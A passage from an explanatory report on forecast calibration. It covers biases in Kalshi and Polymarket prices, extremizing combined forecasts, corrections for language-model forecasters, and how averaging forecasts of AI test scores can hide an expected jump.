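Bürgi and colleagues collected prices for 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They recorded the last price before each market closed and, where possible, the price at the same time on each of the ten previous days. Counting both the yes and no sides of every trade, they had 313,972 prices.

On Kalshi, buyers of contracts that cost 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while contracts above 50 cents earned a small profit. The pricing errors were modest. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to the yes contracts implies that those priced at 5 cents won about 3.4% of the time and those at 95 cents about 96.5%. The line crosses zero profit at about 51 cents, so prices across the exchange were compressed toward roughly 50%. Kalshi also doesn't allow prices below 1 cent, and that minimum alone makes contracts overpriced when they have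 almost no chance of paying out.

Every trade on Kalshi has a maker, who posts an offer, and a taker, who accepts it. The average return was −9.6% for makers and −31.5% for takers, who also paid fees. A 5-cent contract counts as much as a 95-cent one in these figures, so the many cheap contracts that lost everything lower both averages. Makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%.

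To explain these returns, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which people with stronger opinions become takers. With disagreement alone, the model predicted that makers would earn their best returns on cheap contracts, but they lost money on those. The model fitted well when the average belief was about 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so that an event with a 15% chance was judged about 18% likely. Bürgi and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to overestimate small probabilities, but random error near the ends of the scale could have a similar effect on the average.

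Bürgi and colleagues note that Joyce Berg and Thomas Rietz found no such bias on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running university exchange. On Kalshi, the estimated bias in early 2025 was less than half its 2024 size.

### Differences by subject and time

Contracts on different subjects need very different corrections. Le used 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket to estimate calibration slopes by subject and time remaining. The table shows some of the results. A slope above 1 means prices were too moderate.

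| Subject | Kalshi, last hour | Kalshi, 12–24 hours | Kalshi, 1 week–1 month | Kalshi, over 1 month | Polymarket, over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.09 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.32 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 1.06 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 | – |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 | – |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 | – |

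Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the Kalshi slope was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month ahead. With an intercept of zero, a slope of 1.32 turns a price of 70 cents into a probability of about 75%, and a price of 5 cents into about 2%. The correction can be larger for politics, where a slope of 1.83 a week before the outcome turns 70 cents into about 83%.

Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before the outcome. Le suggests that traders overreact to the latest forecast. Entertainment prices were too extreme at most horizons, including the longest, so even Kalshi's long-range prices aren't always compressed.

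The effect of time is also less consistent on Polymarket. More than a month ahead, all three slopes were above 1, but only the sports slope was higher than it was between a week and a month ahead. The politics slope was lower, at 1.09 compared with 1.68. With a slope of 1.09, a price of 70 cents means a probability of about 72%, and 5 cents means about 4%. Applying Kalshi's average slope to a Polymarket contract could therefore correct it far too much.

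Le hypothesizes that political prices stay near the middle because committed supporters of each side place large opposing bets. On Kalshi, large political trades had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for single-contract trades. Le found no clear difference by trade size on Polymarket.

The large number of trades also makes the slopes look more certain than they are, because thousands of trades in one contract share a single outcome and one election can settle many contracts. When Le allowed for trades in the same contract sharing an outcome, the uncertainty about the effect of trade size in political markets more than doubled.

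The Kalshi studies also disagree about political markets. Le found the strongest compression there, whereas Bürgi and colleagues found one of the weakest biases, with an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Le left out the most extreme prices and included trades made months in advance. Bürgi and colleagues kept the extreme prices, which made up much of their data, but looked at most ten days ahead. They saw no steady change in the bias over those ten days, so if the time left until a market resolves affects the bias on Kalshi, it probably does so mostly over longer periods.

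*Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that the Iowa markets outperformed polls over long horizons, but that a market can be accurate overall and still be poorly calibrated at probabilities near 0 or 1.

Whether longshot buyers lose or gain can depend on how researchers weight the contracts. One event can include several contracts, as when Polymarket listed a separate one for each candidate in the 2024 US presidential election. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost 6% on average when each contract counted equally, but gained 4% when each event counted equally. When each dollar counted equally, they lost 19%, though the uncertainty range ran from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. Favorites earned a small profit in all three calculations. In sports, the largest category by number of contracts, longshots didn't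 lose money overall.

### A lean toward yes

In some markets, "yes" contracts are overpriced at every price level, not just at low prices. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and separated contracts about a particular company or person from those about broad matters such as inflation or stock indexes. Contracts about a company or person were priced, on average, 4.5 points above the rate at which they paid out. Those priced in the forties paid out only 37% of the time. The average gap for broad contracts was just 0.2 points.

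The other categories fell between these two, with average gaps of 3.1 points in entertainment, 1.3 in sports, 1.1 in politics and 1.0 in weather. Bürgi and colleagues' results for entertainment are consistent with this, since their fitted line implies that yes contracts are overpriced even at 95 cents.

Correcting for a lean toward yes can move a forecast in the opposite direction from correcting for compression. The table's middle column corrects for compression, using Le's average slope of 1.32 and an intercept of zero. The right-hand column corrects for a lean toward yes, using a slope of 1 and an intercept of −0.35, which roughly reproduces the 37% that Bartlett and O'Hara found for contracts priced in the forties.

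| Price of a yes contract | Probability if prices are compressed | Probability if prices lean toward yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 2% | 4% |
| 30 cents | 25% | 23% |
| 50 cents | 50% | 41% |
| 70 cents | 75% | 62% |
| 95 cents | 98% | 93% |

Both corrections lower the price of an unlikely event, but they move the price of a likely one in opposite directions. Le estimated an intercept along with each slope, but Le's correction formula uses only the slope. If a market's prices are also biased toward yes, the formula could raise a 70-cent price that should fall.

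Yang (2026), in *Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?*, also found a lean toward yes in 290,730 contracts and questions from six platforms. Yang's model shifts every probability in the same direction, so an event with a true probability of 10% trades at about 13.5 cents, and one with a true probability of 90% would trade at about 93 cents. Yang presents this shift as a cause of the favorite-longshot bias because it overprices longshots by a larger percentage, but it would also make favorites too expensive rather than too cheap.

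The shift was larger for longer-lasting contracts and close to zero for those with more than $10,000 of trading. Yang interprets the shift as a risk premium. That can't be the full explanation, because Metaculus and Good Judgment, two forecasting sites where people compete for reputation and not money, had larger shifts than Kalshi or Polymarket. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, prices leaned toward no.

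This predictable error may persist because trading against it is risky. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that a trader who only sold yes contracts on companies and people would have earned more than twice as much as the makers who took both sides, but with over three times the variation in profit from market to market. The worst fifth of the trader's results all came from markets where the answer was yes, often because better-informed buyers had arrived first. The error also grew from late 2024 to early 2026 as trading expanded.

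### Evidence on technology and AI contracts

None of these studies reports calibration for AI contracts alone. The closest category is Polymarket's "Tech". Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe analyzed 3,656 of its contracts whose outcomes were known by the end of March 2026. When each contract counted equally, buyers who paid less than 10 cents lost 21% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 36%, and buyers who paid 90 cents or more gained 0.8%. When each dollar counted equally, the loss below 10 cents was 19%, but the confidence interval included zero.

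These results are consistent with compression, but they don't provide a calibration slope. If every cheap contract lost 21%, a price of 5 cents would mean a probability of about 4%, not the 2% implied by Le's average slope. The loss also includes many contracts priced far below 5 cents, where a small error in probability produces a large percentage loss.

The other studies don't provide an estimate for AI either. Le puts technology launches in a large "Other" group on Polymarket and doesn't estimate a slope for that group. Bartlett and O'Hara include 41 contracts about OpenAI's governance among those on companies and people, but give no separate result for them. If AI contracts resemble the contracts on companies and people, their prices may be too high at every level, including for likely events.

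Questions with distant deadlines are especially hard to study. A contract on whether an AI system will do something by 2030 can settle early if the answer is yes, but usually has to wait until the deadline if the answer is no. A sample of settled contracts will therefore contain too many yeses, which can make longshots look like better bets than they were. For now, anyone who wants to correct the market price of an AI breakthrough has to use a slope estimated from politics, sports or another subject, and those slopes differ too much to give a single answer.

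## Does making a crowd's forecast more extreme improve it?

Extremizing, or making a combined forecast more extreme, has improved accuracy for several crowds. How much it helps depends on the crowd, the point the forecast is moved away from, and how far it is moved. On one large forecasting site, the gain later almost disappeared, and some groups' forecasts should be moved toward the middle instead.

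### The two formulas

The usual method takes the geometric mean of odds and raises it to a power, d. If n forecasters give odds of o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, then

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(d/n)

On the log-odds scale, this multiplies the forecasters' average by d. The forecast moves away from 50% if d is above 1 and toward it if d is below 1. For the earlier forecasts of 1%, 10% and 40%, setting d to 1.5 lowers the combined forecast from 8.3% to 2.7%.

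The same correction works on a mean, a median or a market price. It turns a probability p into p^d/(p^d + (1 − p)^d), which is the calibration equation with a slope of d and an intercept of 0.

The other formula measures distance from the prior instead of from 50%. If L is the forecasters' average log odds and L₀ is the log odds of the prior, then

combined log odds = L₀ + d(L − L₀)

The two formulas agree when the prior is 50%. Otherwise they can move a forecast in opposite directions, as in the earlier example of a 30% forecast of rain in a place where it rains on 20% of days.

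If n forecasters share a prior and have independent evidence, the centered formula follows exactly from Bayes' rule with d = n. Each person's evidence moves the log odds some distance from L₀, and the combined forecast should move by the sum of those distances, which is n times their average. If everyone has the same evidence, the right d is 1. For calibrated forecasters whose evidence partly overlaps, the right d is usually between 1 and n.

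*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gives an example of the error caused by using the wrong center. The prior is 80%, or odds of 4, and two forecasters with independent evidence each say 89%, or odds of 8. Each has found evidence that doubles the odds, so their combined forecast should be odds of 16, or 94%. The first formula with d = 2 instead multiplies 8 by 8, which counts the prior twice and gives odds of 64, or 98.5%.

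### Fitting d and overfitting it

To fit d, researchers try different values on questions with known outcomes and keep the one with the best average score. One of the values they try is d = 1, which means no correction, so the fitted value can't score worse than no correction on those questions, but it can easily score worse on new ones.

Suppose a crowd is perfectly calibrated and gives 20 independent events a 70% chance each. On average 14 will happen, but there is about a 24% chance that 16 or more will. If exactly 16 happen, the best forecast in hindsight would have been 80%, and the fitted d is 1.64. Applying that d to the next 20 such events would worsen the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.22. There is also about a 23% chance that 12 or fewer of the first 20 will happen, which would make the same crowd look overconfident.

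More questions reduce this problem, but a value of d that was right for past forecasters may still be wrong for new ones, or for the same people answering questions on another subject.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model*, estimated d from forecasts by more than 1,300 people about 69 geopolitical events. Their range for the best value was 1.161 to 3.921. A forecast of 70% would become 73% at the low end and 97% at the high end. The whole range is above 1, which is good evidence that the crowd's forecasts were too moderate, but much weaker evidence of how far to move them.

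The Good Judgment Project, which collected these forecasts, also extremized the combined forecasts it entered in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. But forecasts from its teams of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing, so one value of d would not have suited everyone even within this project.

### Choosing d without past data

In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for a correction that works reasonably well however the experts' information overlaps. They scored each method by how much of the possible improvement over the prior it achieves, with 0 for reporting the prior and 1 for knowing everything the experts collectively know. They asked how low each method's score could fall if an adversary chose what each expert knows.

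Without some restriction on what information the experts can have, any formula for combining their forecasts will fail in some cases. Suppose two experts each see one of two coin tosses, and the question is whether the results differ. Each expert says 50%, and no formula can get the answer from those two numbers, even though the experts would know it if they told each other what they saw.

Neyman and Roughgarden rule out such cases with an assumption they call projective substitutes. Roughly, each expert's information must be worth less when the other experts' information is already known. More exactly, if two groups of experts both learn what another expert knows, this must not make it harder for one group to predict the other's estimate. The table shows the guaranteed scores for three methods under this assumption.

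| Number of experts | Trust one expert at random | Average the experts | Average, then move away from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 |

For a large group of k experts, averaging guarantees about 1.866/k, while extremizing guarantees about 2.598/k. The extremizing factor that achieves the higher guarantee approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the group grows.

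This factor is a compromise between the case where all the experts have the same information and the case where their information is independent. It limits the damage in both cases, but it isn't an estimate of the best factor for a typical crowd.

The result also concerns estimates of quantities, such as economic growth, with squared error as the penalty. Neyman and Roughgarden did not prove that it extends to multiplying log odds by √3. The guarantee requires a known prior. Without one, no method can guarantee more than 0.360 for five experts, which is only slightly more than the 0.336 that plain averaging guarantees.

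Chen and colleagues (2026) support this last point for probabilities. They studied two experts whose evidence is independent once the underlying state of the world is known, and who report to someone who doesn't know the prior. They looked for the value of d, centered on 50%, that minimizes the worst-case error relative to someone who knows everything. If the underlying state settles the outcome, the best value is only about 1.03, whereas it would be 2 with a known prior. Not knowing the prior removes almost all of the reason to extremize these two forecasts.

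If the underlying state might leave the outcome uncertain, as when the weather makes rain likely but not certain, the best value of d is about 1.17. The excess squared error of these rules is at most 0.023 or 0.026, depending on the case, compared with 0.0625 for the mean. Most of this improvement must come from averaging log odds instead of probabilities, because a d this close to 1 changes little.

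In *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, Guo, Li and Mu (2026) drop the assumptions about evidence and assume only that each forecaster is calibrated. They imagine two forecasters who predict rain over a long period, which the table divides into thirds.

| Days | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Actual frequency of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
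| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The last column follows from calibration alone. Forecaster 2 says 2/3 only in the first third of the days, so it must rain on 2/3 of those days. Forecaster 1 says 1/3 throughout the first two thirds, so it must rain on 1/3 of those days overall. The rainy days in the first third already account for that total, so it never rains in the middle third.

Making the average more extreme around 50% cannot reproduce these answers, whatever the value of d. When one forecaster says 1/3 and the other says 2/3, their average log odds are zero, so multiplying by d leaves the forecast at 50%, although it should be 67%. Here, a record of how often each pair of forecasts occurs solves the problem. Usually such a record only narrows the possibilities, so Guo and colleagues show how to choose the decision with the best guaranteed payoff across the possibilities that remain.

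### Tests on Metaculus

On Metaculus, a factor near √3 worked about as well as one chosen with hindsight. The table compares methods on 899 resolved yes/no questions. All the methods give more weight to recent forecasts, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Extremized from 50%, d = 1.55 (chosen with hindsight) | 0.111 | 0.350 |
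| Extremized from 50%, d near √3 | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Extremized from 36%, d near √3 | 0.106 | 0.340 |

Pushing forecasts away from 50% improved the Brier score by 0.005. Overfitting can't easily explain this, because the extremizing factor, about √3, came from theory and not from these questions. Pushing them away from 36% instead, the share of these questions that resolved yes, improved the score by another 0.005. Nobody could have known that exact share in advance, but it had been fairly stable, so earlier questions might have given a similar number.

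Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than either correction. Without that weighting, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.130 instead of 0.116. Old forecasts were made before recent news, and extremizing can't add that information.

The gain from extremizing also seems to have faded. By Metaculus's measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020, but only 4% underconfident from 2020 to 2021. A 2021 test repeatedly fitted d to the last 100 resolved questions and applied it to later ones, as a forecaster could have done at the time. Over about 200 recent questions, the extremized forecasts performed almost the same as the median and the ordinary geometric mean of odds. The 899 questions include the earlier years, so much of the gain in the table may come from underconfidence that the forecasters had already largely corrected.

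The forecasters may have become more skilled. They may also have shared more information, because people who can see the crowd's forecast can use it in making their own. Either change can make a correction fitted to an old crowd too strong for a new one. Anyone extremizing Metaculus forecasts should at least fit d to recent questions and check it on later ones.

### When to move a forecast inward

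A combined forecast should move toward the middle when its members exaggerate by more than pooling their separate evidence would justify. Suppose the prior is 50% and two people each have evidence that supports a forecast of 70%, but they overstate its log odds by half and say 78%. If they have the same evidence, the right answer is 70%, so the combined forecast should move inward, with d at 1/1.5, or 0.67. If their evidence is independent, the right answer is 84.5%, so the same forecasts should be combined and moved outward, with d at 2/1.5, or 1.33.

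In *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne, Jose and Winkler (2022) use "antiextremizing" to mean moving a forecast inward, toward the base rate (how often such events usually happen) rather than 50%. They found that the mean forecast more often needs this correction when some forecasts are above the base rate and others are below it.

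This can happen even with calibrated forecasters. Suppose the base rate is 10%, and two people with independent evidence say 4% and 30%. Their mean is 17%, but Bayes' rule gives 14%, so the mean should move toward the base rate. The mean gives too little weight to the 4% forecast, which reflects strong evidence against the event but is only 6 points below the base rate.

The geometric mean of odds for the same two forecasts is 12%, which should move outward to 14%. Whether a forecast needs extremizing can therefore depend on which average was used. A value of d fitted to means shouldn't be applied to geometric means of odds, or the reverse.

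### Forecasts by language models

Some language models also hedge toward 50% when they forecast events. In an example from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's o3 estimated the chance that a swimmer's world record would survive another month. The record had lasted 14 years, and o3 reasoned that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week. It then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks.

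Alur and colleagues suspect that this habit comes from training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Their changes to the models' instructions mostly failed to fix it.

Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, instead corrects the forecasts afterward. Ten AI agents separately search for news and each give a probability. A supervising model looks for disagreements, runs more searches to settle them, and replaces their average only when it is highly confident in its revision. The system then multiplies the log odds of the result by √3. Alur and colleagues call this step Platt scaling, after a standard method for correcting a model's probabilities, and show that it is mathematically the same as extremizing.

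This correction raises the swimming record forecast from 97% to 99.8%. But it also makes forecasts more extreme when they may already have been about right. For example, the model estimated a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month, when such indexes had historically risen in about 61% of months. Multiplying the log odds by √3 raises that forecast to 67%. The index did rise, but one outcome can't show whether 60% or 67% was the better forecast.

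The correction improved forecasts on average. Alur and colleagues tested the system on 498 questions from ForecastBench, which collects questions from prediction markets and public datasets. The average of ten forecasts had a Brier score of 0.1140, and the supervisor lowered it to 0.1125. The full system, including the correction, scored 0.1076. The correction seems to have lowered the score by about 0.005, roughly three times as much as the supervisor did. The median forecast of a group of superforecasters scored 0.1110, but the system's advantage over them was not statistically significant.

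The same test shows that a correction fitted to one collection of questions can work less well on another. Alur and colleagues used √3 to avoid fitting d to the questions they were testing. When they fitted the correction to all of the questions except the one being forecast, the score was 0.1071, barely better than with √3. When they fitted it to a different collection of questions, the score was 0.1104, which was still better than with no correction, but by less than half as much.

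In hindsight, the best d was 2.27 for the AI system and 1.72 for the superforecasters. So the superforecasters' median was also too moderate, unlike many of the superforecaster team averages in the Good Judgment Project. Even when Alur and colleagues corrected the superforecasters' median using its best d, the AI system with a d of √3 scored slightly better.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. A forecast near 0% or 100% that was already right has a nearly perfect Brier score, so making it more extreme improves the score little. Making any forecast more extreme worsens its score if it was on the wrong side of 50%.

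### Whether newer models need the correction

Tests from 2026 give less reason to extremize forecasts made by AI by default. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, built a forecasting system that keeps a running summary of its evidence and current estimate. When the system ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, correcting its forecasts with a fitted slope and intercept produced no statistically clear gain overall on ForecastBench.

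In preliminary tests with another model, Kimi K2.5, the correction did help a little. Murphy measures accuracy with the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so higher is better. Lowering the Brier score from 0.090 to 0.084, for example, adds one point. The standard correction added 1.48 points when the system wasn't given the crowd's forecast and 0.72 points when it was. Murphy suggests that the model needs less correction when it is given the crowd's forecast because that forecast is a good starting point.

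Murphy also tried a method that could either pull the average of several runs toward 50% or leave it unchanged. The data supported leaving it unchanged. This is evidence against moving Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged forecasts toward 50%, but not against extremizing, because the method couldn't move forecasts away from 50%.

A larger comparison suggests that some combined model forecasts do need to be made less extreme. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined the forecasts of pairs drawn from 70 language models on ForecastBench questions. One of its methods multiplies each model's log odds by a fitted weight and adds the results. If both models give the same forecast, the sum of the weights acts as d.

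Peng and colleagues divided the models into groups that had answered the same questions. In the nine groups with at least 4,000 shared questions, the weights for the best pair added up to between 0.65 and 0.85. With a sum of 0.75, two forecasts of 90% become a combined forecast of 84%. In the 16 groups with at least 1,000 shared questions, the sums ranged from 0.76 to 1.58, and seven were below 1. The sums may not be typical of the best models, because they come only from the pairs that did best on the test questions, and the strongest model in each group was left out of the pairs.

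The sums may be low partly because the models lean toward yes and this method has no intercept to correct for that. Peng and colleagues also tried adding weighted probabilities instead of log odds. In the nine larger groups, the weights for the best pairs summed to between 0.66 and 0.79, which lowers every forecast where the two models agree. At least one pair combined this way matched or beat the strongest single model in eight of the nine groups, compared with five for the log-odds method. Lowering all the forecasts may have worked better than moving them toward 50% because the models expected too many events to happen.

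Correcting one model also helped less than combining two. Peng and colleagues gave each of the weaker models its own fitted slope and intercept, but the best corrected model matched the best pair in only two of the 16 groups. A slope and intercept only change how strongly a model's existing information counts, so they can't add new information as a second forecast can.

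## How can combining forecasts of scores and dates hide a jump?

People also forecast AI test scores and when AI will reach them. Combining these forecasts can hide a jump that some or all forecasters expect. This can happen when they disagree about the date, when only a minority expects the jump, or when they all rely on the same published trend. Extremizing around 50% doesn't solve any of these problems.

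### Disagreement about the date

Suppose eleven forecasters each expect a test score to jump from 20 to 90 in a single year, but each names a different year from 2027 to 2037. The table shows the mean and median of the scores they forecast for some of those years.

| Year | Forecasters who expect 90 by then | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 | 26 | 20 |
| 2029 | 3 | 39 | 20 |
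| 2031 | 5 | 52 | 20 |
| 2032 | 6 | 58 | 90 |
| 2034 | 8 | 71 | 90 |
| 2037 | 11 | 90 | 90 |

The mean forecast rises by 6.4 points every year with no jump, although none of the eleven forecasters expects steady progress. The median jumps in 2032, which makes that year look far more certain than it is, since only one of the eleven named it.

The smooth mean is misleading partly because people can mistake the yearly averages for a path that the score might follow. A single forecaster who was sure of the leap but thought all eleven years equally likely would have the same expected scores. For 2029, 39 is the forecast with the lowest expected squared error, even though the score will be either 20 or 90. If we asked for the largest gain in any one year, all eleven forecasters would answer 70 points, so the average would also be 70.

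Disagreement about dates also doesn't make forecasts too low on average. The mean forecast for 2029 is 51 points too low if the leap comes that year, but the mean for 2034 is 51 points too high if the leap doesn't come until 2035. Such disagreement can explain why a crowd's forecast looked smooth, but not why AI scores were repeatedly higher than the forecast.

Extremizing doesn't restore the leap. The crowd gives each year a 9% chance of containing the leap, and extremizing with d = 1.5 lowers that to 3%. The eleven chances then add up to only 34%, although everyone is certain that the leap will come in one of those years. Extremizing the chance that the leap has happened by each year instead makes the mean path steeper, but its largest annual gain is still less than 10 points.

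### Epidemics and storms

Epidemic forecasters face a similar problem. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical island of a million people whose epidemiologists know everything about a coming virus except when it will arrive. They simulate epidemics that differ only in their starting date, then summarize the simulations one day at a time. Based on this summary, the islanders prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000 infections, even though every simulated epidemic peaks above 4,000.

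Juul and colleagues found the same problem in three sets of simulations made for Denmark's COVID-19 forecasts. In these sets, 38%, 54% and 67% of the simulated curves' peaks lay above the 75th percentile for their day, depending on how much social distancing the simulations assumed. If the curves never crossed, each would keep its rank from day to day, and the share would be 25%.

The median keeps the leap in the AI example because the forecasters' paths don't cross. Someone who expects the leap earlier never has a lower forecast than someone who expects it later, so the median path is the path of the forecaster who named 2032. Epidemic curves rise and fall, so they cross, and even the median can miss the peak. The paths of AI forecasters could cross too, for example if those who expect an early leap also expect a small one.

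Averaging weather forecasts can hide a storm when they disagree about its position. *Basic ensemble Products*, a guide from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, describes forecasts made by running many simulations from slightly different starting conditions. If all the simulations contain an intense storm with gales, but in different places, their mean shows only a shallow area of low pressure with weak winds.

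ECMWF advises forecasters to look at the individual simulations or at probabilities as well as the mean. It calculates the chance of extreme gusts over 24 hours because knowing that they may come matters more than knowing exactly when. Juul and colleagues similarly suggest counting the simulations in which hospital admissions exceed a given level on any day. Applied to the eleven AI forecasters, this approach gives a 100% chance of a leap at some time from 2027 to 2037.

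Averaging hides a jump only if forecasters expect one but disagree about when it will come. If they agree on the date, the average jumps too, and if they all expect gradual progress, the smooth average represents their views well. We can't tell which case applies from the combined forecast alone, so we need the individual forecasts.

Some forecasters may also expect an event to happen after the period being forecast, or never. Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025), in *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, had this problem when forecasting the first hard freeze of autumn in Norway and nearby regions, because some weather simulations ended before any freeze. They combined the chances that the freeze had not yet happened by each date, instead of averaging dates. Suppose five people forecast an AI result for 2027, 2028, 2030, 2040 and never. Their forecasts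 have no mean date, but the crowd's chance of the result is 40% by 2028, 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. If three of the five had said never, the median answer would be never, even though two people expected the result.

### A minority that expects the jump

Suppose 80% of forecasters expect a score of about 40 next year and 20% expect about 90. Each gives a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. There are three common ways to combine these forecasts.

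The linear pool averages the probabilities forecasters give to each score, while quantile averaging averages the scores they give at each level of probability. For example, the majority sees a 10% chance of a score below 33.6, and the minority sees a 10% chance of a score below 83.6. The weighted average of those scores is 43.6, so the combined forecast has a 10% chance of a score below 43.6. The median uses the middle forecaster's probability at each score, which here reproduces the majority's forecast.

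| Method | Mean score | Standard deviation | Chance of a score above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 | 5 | Almost 0% |
| Quantile averaging | 50 | 5 | Almost 0% |
| Linear pool | 50 | 20.6 | 19.5% |

The median does not reflect the minority's forecast. Quantile averaging moves the forecast toward the minority but centers it on 50, a score that no forecaster expects. Only the linear pool keeps a substantial chance of a score near 90. Extremizing that chance around 50% with d = 1.5 would lower it from about 20% to 11%.

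Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, showed that the linear pool and quantile averaging always have the same mean, but that quantile averaging gives a sharper forecast. The variance of the linear pool is the average of the forecasters' variances plus the variance of their means, which is 25 + 400 = 425 in this example. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proved that the variance from quantile averaging never exceeds the average of the forecasters' variances, however far apart their forecasts are. In this example, quantile averaging gives a standard deviation of 5 whether the minority expects 60 or 90.

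### Whether to keep the disagreement

The better method depends on why the forecasters disagree. Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023), in *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, tested the linear pool and quantile averaging on simulated disease outbreaks in a population of 1,000. Two of their four models assumed that immunity wears off, and two assumed that it lasts. The year's total was usually 500 to 1,000 cases if the outbreak died out after one wave and 1,500 to 2,000 if the disease persisted. The linear pool kept both possibilities. Quantile averaging put one of its peaks between 1,000 and 1,500 cases, a range that neither kind of outbreak would normally produce. The linear pool gave the better forecast in 84% of simulated outcomes.

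The models' forecasts of the number of cases in the worst week differed mainly because of their different estimates of how fast the disease spreads. When the true rate was the average of those estimates, quantile averaging did better in 71% of outcomes.

AI forecasters who measure the same trend slightly differently resemble the models that disagreed about the rate of spread, so it makes sense to average their forecasts. But when they disagree about whether a new training method will work, quantile averaging may give a predicted score that is too high if the method fails and too low if it succeeds.

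Even the linear pool may give the minority the wrong weight. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a weighted average is correct when the forecasts describe mutually exclusive circumstances and each forecast's weight is the probability of its circumstance. If the high score depends on the new method, the minority's weight should be the chance that the method works, not the share of forecasters who expect it to work. If that chance is 50%, half of the combined probability should be near 90, even if only 20% of forecasters expect such a score.

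The linear pool can also exaggerate the chance of a jump. Cunen and colleagues cite a proof by Gneiting and Ranjan that the pool is too spread out when it combines calibrated forecasts. Suppose two forecasters predict scores of 45 and 55 from independent evidence, each with a standard deviation of 10, and nothing else is known about the score. The linear pool gives a 3.7% chance of a score above 70, and quantile averaging gives 2.3%. Someone with both forecasters' evidence would predict 50 with a standard deviation of 7.1, which gives only a 0.2% chance of a score above 70. Both methods overstate the chance because they fail to add up the forecasters' separate evidence, which is also why combined yes/no forecasts are too moderate.

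### Tests of the linear pool and quantile averaging

Studies of real forecasts disagree about which method is better. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler found that quantile averaging outperformed the linear pool on professional forecasts of US economic growth and inflation, both when the pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident.

Cooke analyzed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered 580 questions with known answers. Quantile averaging failed a calibration test at the 5% level in 28 studies, compared with only 2 for the linear pool. Its forecasts were more precise, which largely made up for this on Cooke's combined measure of accuracy and precision. Quantile averaging scored 0.14 on average, and the linear pool scored 0.15.

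The experts' overconfidence probably explains much of the difference in calibration. Only 26% of the experts passed the same test individually, and the linear pool's extra spread can compensate when individual forecasts are too narrow. But quantile averages aren't always too narrow. *CALQA* (2026) notes that averaged intervals in the M4 forecasting competition were mostly too wide.

None of these comparisons focused on sudden jumps, and a method can do well on ordinary questions by ignoring a minority that is usually wrong. Howerton and colleagues added a fifth model with an unrealistically high rate of spread, then tried leaving out the highest and lowest probabilities at each number of cases. This improved the linear pool in 69% of outcomes. But they chose that rate from outside the range used to generate the outcomes, so the test shows the benefit of removing an incorrect outlier, and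 the same rule would also remove a correct one.

The median is the most extreme version of this rule. It hides a jump only if fewer than half of the forecasters expect one. If 51% expect a score of 90 and 49% expect 40, the median is 90, which hides the cautious forecasts instead.

### Reliance on the same trend

A crowd can also miss a jump when its members have good evidence for one but all start from the same published trend. Suppose the trend implies a score of 40 next year. Each of nine forecasters also has private evidence, perhaps from testing a different unreleased model. Their private estimates average 60. Each estimate is as precise as the trend, and the errors are independent.

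Each forecaster rightly gives equal weight to the trend and the private estimate, so the average forecast is 50. But someone with all ten pieces of evidence would give each a weight of one tenth:

(40 + 9 × 60)/10 = 58

The trend makes up half of every forecast, so it gets half the weight in the average. It should get only a tenth, because it is one piece of evidence.

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, proposed a way to correct this error. Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, sets out their model, in which a person with private evidence forecasts

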